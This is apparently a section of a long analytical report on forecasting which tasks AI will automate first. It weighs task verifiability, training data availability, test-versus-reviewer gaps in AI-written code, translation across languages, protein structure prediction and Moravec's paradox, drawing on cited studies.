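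### Success rates in everyday use

Records of what people ask AI to do avoid artificial prompts but have other problems. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) analysed conversations from November 2025, mostly with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude itself judged whether each task had succeeded and how long it would have taken a person.

Among requests sent through Anthropic's programming interface, mostly by businesses, success fell from about 60% on tasks under an hour to roughly 45% on tasks of five hours or more. If typical tasks in those two groups take half an hour and six hours, the slope is a little under 0.6 per tenfold increase in task length, between the MIT figure and METR's. The fitted line crosses 50% at 3.5 hours, compared with METR's horizon of about two hours for the same model. In the Claude chat app, success fell more slowly, and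 extrapolating the line puts the 50% point at about 19 hours.

Anthropic gives two reasons for the long horizons. People in a chat can break a task into smaller steps and correct mistakes along the way. They also tend to bring tasks they expect to succeed. If people avoid the long tasks that AI does badly, those failures never enter the data and the slope looks flatter than it is. Better models might not raise the success rate, because users may respond with harder work.

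Success also depends on the user. In its March edition, Anthropic (2026) found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier succeeded about 3 percentage points more often than newer users on the same kinds of task. The longer-term users may have learned to use Claude better, or people who did badly may have stopped using it.

The 19-hour figure is therefore weak evidence that AI can do work of that length on its own. If a person divides a two-day job into twenty requests and fixes the errors after each one, the whole job may be recorded as a success. But the person did the planning and checking, and each request was a much shorter task.

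## Verifiability

A person can break a two-day job into twenty requests to an AI only if they can tell a good answer from a bad one at each step. Depending on the work, checking an answer can take anywhere from a glance to years. The AI researchers Jason Wei and Andrej Karpathy both expect this difference to determine what AI learns first.

Wei lists five conditions that make it easier to train AI on a task:

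1. Objective truth: everyone agrees which solutions are good.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: a checker can handle many solutions at once.
4. Low noise: the checker's verdict closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
5. Continuous reward: the checker can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them.

Most benchmarks lack the fifth condition, but Wei notes that averaging pass-or-fail results over many problems does much the same job.

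Karpathy, quoted on Simon Willison's blog (2025), gives three conditions for a setting in which AI can practise. It must be resettable, so that the AI can start again; efficient, so that the AI can make many attempts; and rewardable, so that an automatic process can score each attempt. "Efficient" roughly corresponds to Wei's speed and scale. "Resettable" has no counterpart in Wei's list, and it excludes some work with very clear results. For example, a negotiator may know within a day whether the other side accepted an offer, but can't make the same offer again to people who have never heard it.

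Under Wei's "verifier's law", the ease of training AI on a task "is proportional to how verifiable the task is", and AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. Karpathy calls verifiability the "most predictive feature" of what AI can now automate. Dubach reports in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* that Karpathy thinks AI will eventually be able to automate everything, and that verifiability mainly sets the order. Wei's law is about ease of training, so it predicts an order only if AI companies train on the easy tasks first.

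### Clear instructions, easy tasks and cheap checks

A task is well specified if its instructions leave no doubt about what counts as success, but a well-specified task isn't necessarily verifiable. "Predict whether this volcano will erupt before 2050" is clear, but it may take decades to check the answer. People can also check some things they can't specify, such as whether a picture shows a cat, though nobody has managed to write down rules that define how a cat looks.

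How easy a task is to do differs from how easy its result is to check. Most people can write a decent condolence letter, but no program can reliably score one. A hard Sudoku takes much longer to solve, but checking a finished grid takes seconds.

Wei's essay is mostly about asymmetry, where a task is much easier to check than to do. For training, the time a check takes matters more than how it compares with the time needed to do the task. Wei's example of a task with no asymmetry is adding two 900-digit numbers, since checking the sum by hand takes as long as working it out, but a computer can check millions of such sums in a moment. If a drug takes ten years to discover and one year to test, the asymmetry is large, but a year per attempt is far too slow for training.

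An exact check that takes little effort to run may also measure the wrong thing. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) used written rules to score AI agents on tasks in areas such as banking and travel. It cautions that such a score exactly measures compliance with the rules as written, which may differ from what their author meant. Of 71 successful training runs that the checker marked as violations, 26 involved legitimate actions that the rules wrongly refused.

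### Reward during training

A checker helps train a model by supplying rewards. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem several times, the checker scores each attempt, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Nobody has to show the model a solution, as long as it sometimes finds one itself.

This takes an enormous number of attempts. If a check takes five seconds and a company runs 1,000 checks at once, it can score a million attempts in under an hour and a half. If each check takes an expert an hour, scoring the same million would take about 500 years of full-time work.

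Errors in the checker matter most when the model rarely succeeds. Let $s$ be the share of attempts that are right and $f$ the share of wrong attempts that the checker passes anyway. If the checker also passes every right attempt, the share of rewarded attempts that deserve their reward is:

$$\frac{s}{s + f(1 - s)}$$

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that two earlier checkers for computer-use tasks had false-positive rates of at least 45% and at least 22%. If a model succeeds on one attempt in ten, at most 20% of the first checker's rewards and 34% of the second's would go to successful attempts. A checker with a 1% false-positive rate would raise that share to 92%. But if the model succeeds on only one attempt in a hundred, even that checker would give half its rewards to failed attempts.

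In *Rethinking Verifiability*, Kim distinguishes two ways of using a checker that people often confuse. In one, the checker tests solutions to the problem that somebody wants solved. Google's AlphaEvolve, for example, proposes many solutions, scores them and builds on the best. One problem of this type is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven smaller ones, and an answer is valuable even if the system learns nothing it can use elsewhere.

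In the other case, a company trains a model on problems that already have answers, hoping that it will then solve new ones that don't. Being able to check answers to the new problems matters less than having been able to check the training answers, and less than how closely the two sets of problems resemble each other.

### Checks that an AI runs for itself

A checker can also help after training, while the AI is working. Ryan Greenblatt explains how in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, where "SWE" stands for software engineering. An agent writes tests, runs its program against them, fixes whatever fails and repeats this for days. It may still make foolish decisions, but these rarely ruin the project, because later tests expose them.

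Greenblatt sorts tasks into three groups: those the AI can easily check for itself as it works, those that can be checked in training but that the AI can't readily check while it works, and those that are hard for anyone to check. In Greenblatt's judgement, AI does better on the first group than on the second by a much larger margin than it does on the second than on the third. If so, Wei's law, which is about training, leaves out the larger difference. Nobody has measured either difference.

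Models get less help from rereading their answers than from running tests. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models were best at checking the kinds of task they were best at solving, so their judgement is least reliable on the tasks they are worst at. Sudoku is a partial exception, because its rules give a shortcut for checking that multiplying two matrices (grids of numbers) doesn't have. Running a test doesn't depend on the model's judgement in the same way, although the model may have written a bad test.

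### Preparing a check in advance

People can make a task more verifiable by doing some work beforehand. Wei's example is a competition mathematics problem, which is trivial to mark with the answer key. Without the key, as Kim points out, checking a bare final answer is almost as hard as solving the problem. Checking a program by reading it is slow, but a good set of tests can check it in seconds. Preparation sometimes helps only a little. A list of famous Dutch footballers makes it easier to mark answers to "name a Dutch footballer", but someone still has to look up the obscure ones.

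Preparation saves time when it can be reused across many attempts. If writing the tests takes twenty hours and reviewing one attempt by hand takes one hour, the tests save time from the twenty-first attempt. A company training a model may need thousands of attempts at the same problem, while an office manager who wants one report may need two.

Most real tasks come without a checker, so researchers have begun using AI to write checkers. *Veritas* (2026) describes one such system, whose verdicts matched the official ones better than those of seven simpler systems on all four benchmarks. In the errors the paper found on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, the AI-written checkers mostly rejected correct solutions, while the official ones more often accepted wrong ones. Official tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers write tests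 to confirm one particular change, and such tests may reject a different change that solves the problem equally well.

Building a good checker still takes skill. In the computer-use study, an AI agent reached 70% of the quality of an expert's checker in 5% of the time, but it struggled to find the design decisions that mattered most. The expert's checker agreed with human judges as often as the judges agreed with each other.

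Some tasks have a limit on how accurately they can be checked that no amount of preparation can remove. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that where people irreducibly disagree about the right answer, no checker that always gives the same verdict can be perfectly accurate. If 70% of readers prefer one ending to a story, a checker that always picks that ending will be wrong for the other 30%.

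### Months of software work

Greenblatt tested agents in early 2026 on two software projects that would take a person 3 to 30 years. The agents got guidance that took an hour or two to write, plus occasional reminders to keep going and tidy their code. Greenblatt estimated that they did 3 to 12 months of useful work. One program matched or nearly matched a large commercial product in some respects but had bugs and lacked features. The other was mostly worse than the best free alternative. Both programs had low-quality code.

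From these and similar results, Greenblatt estimated that AI's time horizon was about 20 times as long on easily checked software work that needs no new ideas as on METR's tasks. Greenblatt had expected it to be four times as long. On tasks picked at random inside AI companies, Greenblatt put the horizon at a half or a third of METR's figure. The horizon would then be 40 to 60 times as long on the easily checked work as on ordinary company work, a difference far too large for forecasters who rely on task length to ignore.

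Two projects are a small sample, though, and Greenblatt chose them, kept their details private and judged the results. They also had another advantage besides being easy to check, because much software divides into separate chores. A third trial gives some idea of how much this matters. It was an AI research task that was also easy to check, but somebody had already optimised the starting point and further progress needed good ideas. The agents made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress on it.

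*MirrorCode*, a benchmark Epoch AI built with METR, is more open to inspection. An agent must rebuild one of 25 existing programs without seeing its code, and the new version must match the original's output exactly on a set of tests, some of them hidden. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251, and the best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI thinks the job would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks without AI. The models may have seen some of the original programs in training. Epoch AI doubts that memorization explains the results, since models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorized and failed at others they did seem to have memorized.

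Clark (2026) writes in *Import AI 466* that leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30% on MirrorCode. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 led with 56%, but that every model failed on the most complex programs. All 25 programs have the same kind of test, so differences in verifiability can't explain why models could rebuild some and not others. Size and complexity evidently still matter even when the results are easy to check.

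### Where tests and reviewers disagree

For many tasks, a program can check only part of the work. In METR's *Research Update*, an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model, attempted 18 real tasks from two open-source software projects. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of attempts. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions, including four that had passed, and found none that a project could accept without changes.

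A person would have needed an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four that passed. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor or missing documentation. Verifier's law predicts the documentation problems, because documentation is hard to score automatically. But three of the four also had problems such as bad formatting, which a standard program can detect in seconds. A model can do badly on an easily checked task if nobody has trained it on that task or told it to run the check. Karpathy made a similar point in the talk that Dubach describes, saying that users are "slightly at the mercy" of what AI companies choose to include in training.

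METR repeated the comparison on a larger scale in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes without being told where they came from. Maintainers don't judge consistently, and they accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that the projects had adopted. After adjusting for this, METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI changes that had passed the tests. The agents had one attempt each and no feedback, so METR doesn't conclude that they couldn't do better.

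Scores on the automatic tests also rose faster than the maintainers' acceptance rate, by about 10 percentage points a year. This is weak evidence that AI's advantage in whatever tests can measure is growing. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12.

The boundary between the two kinds of work is also moving. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark meant to measure whether a maintainer would accept a change. It combines hidden tests with criteria that maintainers wrote for each task, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. The criteria turn part of a reviewer's taste into something that AI companies can score, and so perhaps train on.

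### Mathematics beyond the answer key

Mathematics is the best case for verifier's law, but it also shows how loosely people use the word "verifiable". Many competition problems have a short numerical answer, so a company with the answer key can score millions of attempts. Olympiad problems require a proof, which someone has to read. Kim suspects that Google DeepMind and OpenAI trained for the olympiad by having models compare proofs with experts' proofs. Open problems have no answer key or expert proof to compare with.

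AI progressed through all three within a few years, with less than a year between olympiad gold and the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems with definite answers, and that it has helped solve long-standing open problems. The speed surprised forecasters. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026*, Ajeya Cotra looks back at a January prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By summer she had decided it was wrong, though on a closer look she found the case more ambiguous.

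Wei proposed his law before AI solved these open problems, so they are a fairer test of it than the benchmarks he cited. They are also evidence against task length as a predictor, since people had worked on some of them for decades.

Still, most proofs don't meet Wei's conditions, because expert readers are slow and hard to find in large numbers. A program such as Lean can check a proof in seconds, but only after someone has translated it into a formal language. A model can, however, make many small checks along the way, such as testing a conjecture on simple cases or checking whether one line follows from the line before. Kim argues that a problem that is hard to check as a whole may divide into parts that are easy to check, and an agent can then make up its own checks for the parts.

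### Writing, translation and pictures

Several cases fit poorly with the idea that AI masters tasks in order of verifiability. AI could draft a business letter in 2023, two years before it reached gold-medal standard in olympiad mathematics, although a letter is much harder to mark. It could already translate sentences well in 2018. Image generators also became good without any program that could check whether a picture was right.

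However, neither Wei nor Karpathy claimed that AI can learn only what can be checked. In his post, which MarketNews reprinted, Karpathy allows that AI may learn other tasks through generalisation or through what he considers weaker means, such as imitation. A language model learns to write by predicting the next word of existing text, and the text shows whether each prediction was right.

Predicting the next word rewards resemblance to what people wrote, whether or not they wrote it well, and it works for any task with enough recorded examples. Counting this as verification would preserve the law, but it would also make verifiability and data availability the same predictor.

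A better reply is that the early successes in writing and translation came before the training method on which the law depends. Wei ties the importance of verification to reinforcement learning that "finally works in a general sense", and OpenAI released its first models trained to reason in this way only in late 2024. Before then, language models learned mainly by imitation, so there was less reason for easily checked tasks to be automated first. However, this leaves only about two years of evidence on which to judge the law.

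How easily people can check output may also explain which AI systems the public adopted. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, observe that the first widely used AI products were chat, images and short pieces of code, all of which a person can judge in seconds. They expect checking to become the bottleneck as agents take on longer and riskier work, and they fear that competition will push firms to use the output unchecked. Under this argument, verifiability affects when people start using a capability even where it didn't help create it, because a user who can see at once that a picture is wrong can ask for another.

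### A proportion without units

According to Wei's law, the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. This can't be tested because nobody has defined units for either quantity.

Predicting the order in which AI automates tasks requires only a ranking, but the five conditions don't produce one when they conflict. For example, a sales forecast for next month can be checked objectively, but only after a month, while people can judge a joke immediately but disagree about it. We can't tell from the law which of these AI should master first. Task length has many faults, but it puts every task on one scale.

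Obsolete benchmarks do not settle the question either. In *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), Epoch AI declares the familiar kind of test obsolete. Such tests use only text, are easy to grade and take experts a few hours, and any of those features could explain why AI did well on them.

A more serious problem is that people can decide a task was verifiable after AI has done it, and if they do, no evidence could disprove the law. In 2024, a careful rater using Wei's list would probably have said that "prove an open conjecture" did not meet the criteria for speed and scale. Now that AI has proved several, mathematics is the usual example of a verifiable field.

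Hindsight can mislead people in the other direction too, because a checker looks useless when every attempt fails completely. For example, if no model's attempt to repeat a published experiment meets any of a list of twenty requirements, the list can't tell better attempts from worse ones, and the task seems impossible to score. Once attempts meet between five and fifteen requirements, the same list ranks them well. The task is no more verifiable than before, but the models have improved enough for their scores to differ.

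A fair test would therefore have people rate tasks on the five conditions before AI can do them, without knowing how well AI does. The raters would also have to say who or what checks the work. Experts may need weeks to check a proof that a program can check in seconds, so a rating that doesn't name the checker can fit almost any outcome.

### Whether skill carries over

If training on mathematics and code also makes AI better at work that is hard to check, that work would be automated soon after, and verifiability would determine the order of automation only briefly. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review says the central question about METR's latest results is whether training carries over in this way.

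Models trained on math problems with known answers went on to solve problems without known answers, which is evidence that some skill carries over. But a proof is still right or wrong, and its steps resemble those in the training problems. Choosing what to research is less like the problems the models trained on.

Tests of research judgement have so far given discouraging results. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced AI safety researchers scored research proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test used the 92 pairs of proposals for which their preference was strong and confident. Other researchers' scores agreed with those preferences an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were close to chance, although both were among the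 best models at general agent work. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so the test can't rank the models or rule out a modest amount of transfer to research judgement.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations in its November update useful. *TastyBench* found that leading models were bad at predicting how quickly papers would gather citations, though its researchers suspect that citations are a poor measure of research taste. In a discussion of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, one participant argued that if improvement on a single hard-to-check benchmark carried over very well, models would probably be much stronger in general by now.

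Models may be improving even when their scores are low. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models met 65% of the marking criteria on average on a set of Epoch AI's own work tasks, which include planning research projects. Yet *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that no model reached the standard Epoch AI expects of its staff. An employer who asks only whether the work is acceptable would see no progress as models went from meeting 20% of the criteria to 65%, and might then see a large improvement suddenly.

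The pace of that hidden progress matters more for a forecast than today's scores. METR suggested in its first comparison of tests and reviewers that AI might be improving about as fast on work without automatic checks as on other work, but from a lower starting point. In that case, hard-to-check tasks would follow easily checked ones after a roughly constant delay. Greenblatt, however, thinks that AI's taste and judgement improve substantially more slowly than its other skills. One explanation Greenblatt considers is that taste comes mainly from pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and that pretraining advances at perhaps a half to a third of the overall rate. A gain that took two years on easily checked work would then take four to six years on work that depends on judgement.

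## Data availability

What a language model learns in pretraining depends on what people have written. The data-availability rule extends this idea to all of AI and predicts that systems will first master the tasks with the most usable examples. But "data" can mean three things, and a task may have plenty of one and none of the others.

### Examples, records and practice

Labelled examples pair an input with the right answer, such as a photograph with the tag "dog". The model produces an answer, and the training program adjusts the model's connections to make the right answer more likely. Ng attributed nearly all the AI progress he saw in 2016 to this method. By his figures, a photo tagger needed up to hundreds of thousands of labelled pictures, and a speech recogniser needed tens of thousands of hours of transcribed audio. At four hours of work per hour of audio, transcribing 10,000 hours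 would take one person more than 20 working years. Ng told executives that data protected a business better than software did, because a leading team could copy most software within a year or two.

Records of people doing the work include emails, program code, court judgments and repair manuals. People made these records for their own purposes, and a model learns from them by predicting the next word, so nobody has to label them. But most records show finished work without the steps that led to it. For example, a company's annual report doesn't include the argument about how to treat a doubtful debt.

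Self-generated practice consists of a system's own attempts at a task, with a score for each. AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way, and language models now learn this way from problems whose answers a program can check.

From 2015 to 2019, AI learned mainly from labelled examples, and became able to classify photographs and transcribe easy phone calls. From 2020 to 2023, it learned mainly from records, and language models became able to draft business texts and write short programs. Since 2024, practice has driven much of the progress in mathematics and software, though the models still start from records. These periods overlap, since AlphaGo Zero learned from practice in 2017 and protein structure prediction relied on labelled examples in 2020. The categories also overlap. For example, a sentence and its published translation are both a record of a translator's work and a labelled example.

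### The same sentences in 29 languages

Translation is the clearest test of whether data availability matters independently of human effort and verifiability. A competent translator takes about as long to translate a sentence into Fijian as into German, and checking either translation mainly means checking that it preserves the meaning. Human effort and verifiability therefore give little reason to expect AI to learn one long before the other. Data availability, however, predicts that AI will learn to translate into German much earlier.

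Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, had 53 models translate the same English sentences into 29 languages and back. Three AI judges compared the final English with the original, so they didn't have to know the other language. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models averaged 0.88 for German and 0.29 for Fijian. German makes up about 6% of Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages, and Fijian about 0.0001%. Across all 29 languages, the correlation between the score and the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl was 0.86.

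The correlation was equally strong among the Indo-European languages alone, and it was 0.84 among the others, so it probably isn't explained by similarity to English, which might make German easier to translate. AI companies also tune and test their models most carefully in the languages with the most customers, which are mostly the languages with the most text, and this objection is harder to answer.

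Maltese is an exception, scoring about 0.74 despite having one of the smallest shares of web text in the study. Burkert and colleagues suggest that Maltese benefits from carefully prepared translations because it is an official language of the European Union. If so, the result is evidence against using web page counts to measure available data, but not against the importance of data.

Two other studies found similar gaps:

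- Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, sent longer passages through sequences of languages and back to English. Leading open models scored above 88 out of 100 on well-resourced languages and below 50 on poorly resourced ones. A score of 80 is the usual minimum for a usable translation.
- Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation*, asked people who speak two West African languages to rate translations by models from 2024 and 2025. Translations into Hausa, which has 58 million speakers, scored 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5. Those into Fongbe, which has 2.3 million, scored 1.0 to 2.2.

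Checking AI's work is also somewhat harder in languages with little data, so the shortage can hide failures as well as cause them. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2's translations beat those of an older system built for 200 languages, in every language the researchers had judged. It cautions that this doesn't show whether the translations were good, because high-quality material for testing translation is also scarce in these languages.

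The gap between languages is narrowing. From the oldest models in the M-GATE study (May 2024) to the newest (June 2026), the average score for the most poorly resourced languages rose from 0.33 to 0.51, while the average for the best-resourced rose only from 0.82 to 0.85. The best recent models reach about 0.74 on the poorly resourced languages, still below the level of the well-resourced ones two years earlier. Scarce data seems to have delayed good translation by more than two years but not prevented it. Translation therefore has no single capability date. The 2018 result was for Chinese news, and Fongbe still lacked good translation years later.

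### Fifty years of protein structures

AI automated protein structure prediction very early for a task that takes people months or years, and the usual explanation is the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971. More than 60,000 structural biologists have contributed to it, according to *RCSB Protein Data Bank (RCSB.org)*, and by 2022 it held nearly 200,000 structures of proteins and other large molecules. AlphaFold 2 trained on the more than 170,000 available at the time, according to *Structural biology*. *PDBe and PDBe‐KB* cites an estimate that repeating all the experiments would cost about $19 billion, or roughly $100,000 per structure, and says that AlphaFold would not have been possible without them.

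The field also had an unusually clear measure of success. AlphaFold 2 succeeded in 2020 at CASP, a blind contest held every two years. Research groups predict protein structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published, and independent assessors score the predictions. Verifier's law could therefore explain this case too.

RNA, a molecule related to DNA, helps separate the two explanations. Known RNA structures are in the same archive as protein structures, and CASP scores predictions of both in much the same way, but the archive has far fewer RNA structures. In the 2024 contest, most AI predictions for single proteins were about as accurate as experimental error allows anyone to measure. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) report in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* that for RNA, the best deep-learning systems did no better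 than traditional methods, and nearly all predictions were poor unless the archive already held a similar structure. Kretsch, Hummer and colleagues (2025) add in *Assessment of nucleic acid structure prediction in CASP16* that all the top groups relied on human experts. No prediction of a previously unseen natural RNA scored above 0.8 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

A clear measure of success was evidently not enough for AI to predict RNA structures well. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the shortage of known structures is the likelier main reason, but they allow that RNA may be a harder problem. One could test this by training a protein model on only as many structures as are known for RNA. If it still did well, the number of known structures would explain less of the difference between proteins and RNA than people assume.

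Proteins provide some further evidence. AlphaFold also uses the genetic sequences of related proteins, and *A practical guide to FAIR data management in the age of multi-OMICS* notes that it often does badly on proteins with no known relatives and on highly variable proteins such as antibodies. Some proteins switch between two shapes, and earlier work suggested that AlphaFold 2 had predicted the second shape from memory. *AlphaFold2’s training set powers its predictions of fold-switched conformations* (Schafer and Porter, 2024) therefore tested a version of the network trained on fewer structures.

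A program can check a predicted shape only against the experimental structure, so each entry in the archive provides both an example to learn from and the correct answer for checking predictions. The contest made progress visible and let groups compare methods, but it supplied only about a hundred new structures in 2024. The archive probably deserves most of the credit, but the network design deserves some, since the archive and the contest had both existed for many years before AlphaFold 2.

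### When practice can replace examples

A system that can score its own attempts can generate its own training examples, as AlphaGo Zero did. Protein prediction systems can't do this, because scoring their attempts requires laboratory work.

Even with a perfect checker, practice works only if some attempts succeed. Suppose a company runs 10,000 attempts at a problem. If the model succeeds once in a thousand tries, the company gets about ten correct solutions to train on. If it succeeds once in ten million, the company has a 99.9% chance of getting none. Imitating human records can raise the success rate from one in ten million to one in a thousand, so records and practice work better together than either alone. Go was an exception because one side wins every game, however badly both sides play.

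Systems can also make useful data without a checker. Meta used about 135 million machine-made sentence pairs to train its translation system for 1,600 languages, according to *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026). In back-translation, a model translates real text from, say, Wolof into English. Training then runs the other way, with the machine's English as the input and the real Wolof as the answer. This takes advantage of models usually being better at translating from a rare language than into it. The English may contain mistakes, but the model learns to produce Wolof that a person wrote.

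*OpenProteinSet* describes a similar method for proteins. Researchers rebuilding AlphaFold 2 added 270,000 proteins to the training data, using structures that the original AlphaFold 2 had predicted. Their copy scored 73.8 on a later set of CASP proteins, compared with 74.6 for the original. The predicted structures all came from a model that had learned from the archive, so methods like this can extend existing data but still need some to start with.

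How well tacit knowledge resists automation depends on what the knowledge is about. Workers have this knowledge but don't put it into words, and people often expect it to be hard to automate. *AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work* (Latif, 2026) suggests that AI may affect tasks less if they rely on it. Go professionals can't fully explain why a position looks weak, but a program can learn to recognise weak positions by playing them out. But practice won't reveal that a client hates being phoned before noon, or that warehouse staff stopped trusting one of their two stock counts last spring. These facts are specific to one workplace, so an AI could learn them only by asking someone, watching people work or making mistakes that harm the company.

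A lack of such knowledge is a different obstacle from a shortage of training data, because the AI may need to be told very little. It needs a great many sentences to learn Fongbe but only one to learn the client's preference. But nobody knows which sentences to write down until something goes wrong. In the MIT study of work tasks, the researchers removed this problem by putting all the necessary facts in the prompt. An employer would have to do the same for every task, or give the AI the access and time to find the facts itself.

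### Whether data must pass a threshold

Latif's model of freelance work assumes that AI can replace a worker on a task only if data availability exceeds a minimum level. Latif compares the model with a survey of 52 freelancers in Nairobi, but the survey doesn't directly test this assumption.

Translation provides better evidence. Alastruey and colleagues compared translation quality in 1,560 languages with the number of translated documents, most of them single sentences, available for each. They saw quality shift at about 40,000 documents, slightly more than a translated Bible provides, and again at about 1 million. But they used a type of trend line that consists of flat steps, which can make a steady rise look like a series of jumps.

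Their results on a separate test of 275 languages look more gradual. The table gives the scores of Meta's largest model, which measure overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Translated documents available | Into English | From English |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 million | 65.1 | 60.7 |
| 1 million to 50 million | 53.5 | 45.8 |
| 40,000 to 1 million | 38.7 | 30.8 |
| 1,000 to 40,000 | 27.6 | 18.8 |
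| Fewer than 1,000 | 21.6 | 12.6 |

Each boundary is 25 to 50 times lower than the one above it. Scores for translation into English drop by 11 to 15 points at each of the first three boundaries and by 6 at the last, so the ability doesn't appear at a single point. Some languages with fewer than 1,000 documents are translated well, probably because they closely resemble a language with plenty of data. A few with more than a million are translated badly, perhaps because the documents are of poor quality or cover too few subjects.

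A threshold can still exist for a particular user, because a gradual rise will eventually reach the score that user needs. Judging only by the M-GATE scores for German and Fijian, each tenfold increase in a language's share of web text adds about 0.12 to its score. A user who needs 0.75 would then see a threshold at about 0.5% of web text. If the next models scored 0.1 higher at every level of data, the threshold would fall to about 0.08% without any new text in any of the languages. A threshold measured with one generation of models is therefore a poor guide to how much data the next generation will need.

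### Counting data in advance

Forecasters have to measure how much data is available for a task before anyone knows whether AI can do it. Otherwise, as with verifiability, people will see that AI can do the task and conclude that the data must have been plentiful.

One existing method, used in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025), scores each task 0, 1 or 2 for how many examples exist online. Debugging software gets 2, working out business requirements with colleagues gets 1, and adjusting industrial machinery by feel and sound gets 0. These scores are quick to assign, but three levels are too coarse to capture the difference in data between German and Maltese. Hindsight may also have influenced the scores, because by 2025 raters already knew that AI could debug software.

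Counting examples is harder to bias, but the count should include only usable ones. Adjovi and colleagues drew their test sentences from two public collections of almost equal size, one with 992,266 English–Hausa pairs and the other with 915,489 English–Fongbe pairs. When they inspected a sample of pairs, they found garbled characters and Chinese text labelled as Fongbe, and about a third of the sample was religious. Elsewhere they put the existing parallel data for Fongbe at about 47,000 pairs.

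A count of existing examples also misses data that people could create. At an hour a page and 15 sentences a page, one translator could produce 40,000 sentence pairs in about a year and a half, and a team of 37 could produce a million in a year. This would cost far less than the $19 billion in the protein archive. For some languages, the main constraint is finding translators. The Fongbe speakers whom Adjovi and colleagues recruited rated their own writing in the language at 2 out of 5. The cost of producing enough usable examples may therefore be a better predictor than the number that exist today, particularly for valuable tasks, because companies will pay for the data.

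Unrecorded knowledge needs a separate measure. *When Not to Automate* (2026), a protocol for deciding which tasks an organisation should leave to people, asks managers to rate from 1 to 5 how well each task is documented, and to say how many months of training it takes and whether the knowledge is concentrated. But managers may not know how much their staff never write down. A more direct test is to compare how long the same task takes an experienced outsider and someone who already does the job, as METR did with changes to its own code.

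## Physical work, the cost of errors and price

Hospitals hold huge archives of old mammograms, and reading one takes a radiologist a minute or two. Based on human effort and data availability, AI should have taken over this task early, but radiologists still do it. Driverless taxis also took more than a decade to get from road tests to regular service, even though most decisions in city driving take less than a second and cars have recorded vast amounts of it. Three other predictors might explain such delays: how long evolution has refined the skill, how much harm a mistake does, and whether the machine is cheaper than a person.

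### Skills that evolution refined

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at draughts or intelligence tests, but that it was very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. Moravec thought perception and movement had been evolving for so long that people do both superbly without noticing any effort. He estimated that abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so people find it hard because they are still bad at it, but it may not be hard in itself.

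Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, argues that a skill is hard to reproduce only if it is old and also helped its owners survive and have children, so that selection kept improving it. Erdil points out that age alone isn't enough, since communication is an old skill but computers exchange information far faster than people do.

Evolution must have improved the brain's general design and the way it learns, because the genome is too small to store finished skills. By Erdil's estimate, the genome holds about 400 megabytes of information, while the brain's connections hold about 100 terabytes, or 250,000 times as much. AI therefore has to make up for a worse learning method, and it can do so most easily where it can train on far more data than a person sees in a lifetime.

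This version of the argument also uses the variation in people's ability to measure how much evolution has refined a skill. Nearly everyone is good at a highly refined skill, so people mistake it for an easy one. Erdil therefore expects AI to automate a task earlier if the best people are far better at it than the median person with the same training. In December 2024 he put mathematics, research and software among the early tasks, and the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons among the late ones. AI's progress in mathematics and software since then fits his forecast, though AI was already improving fast at both when he made it.

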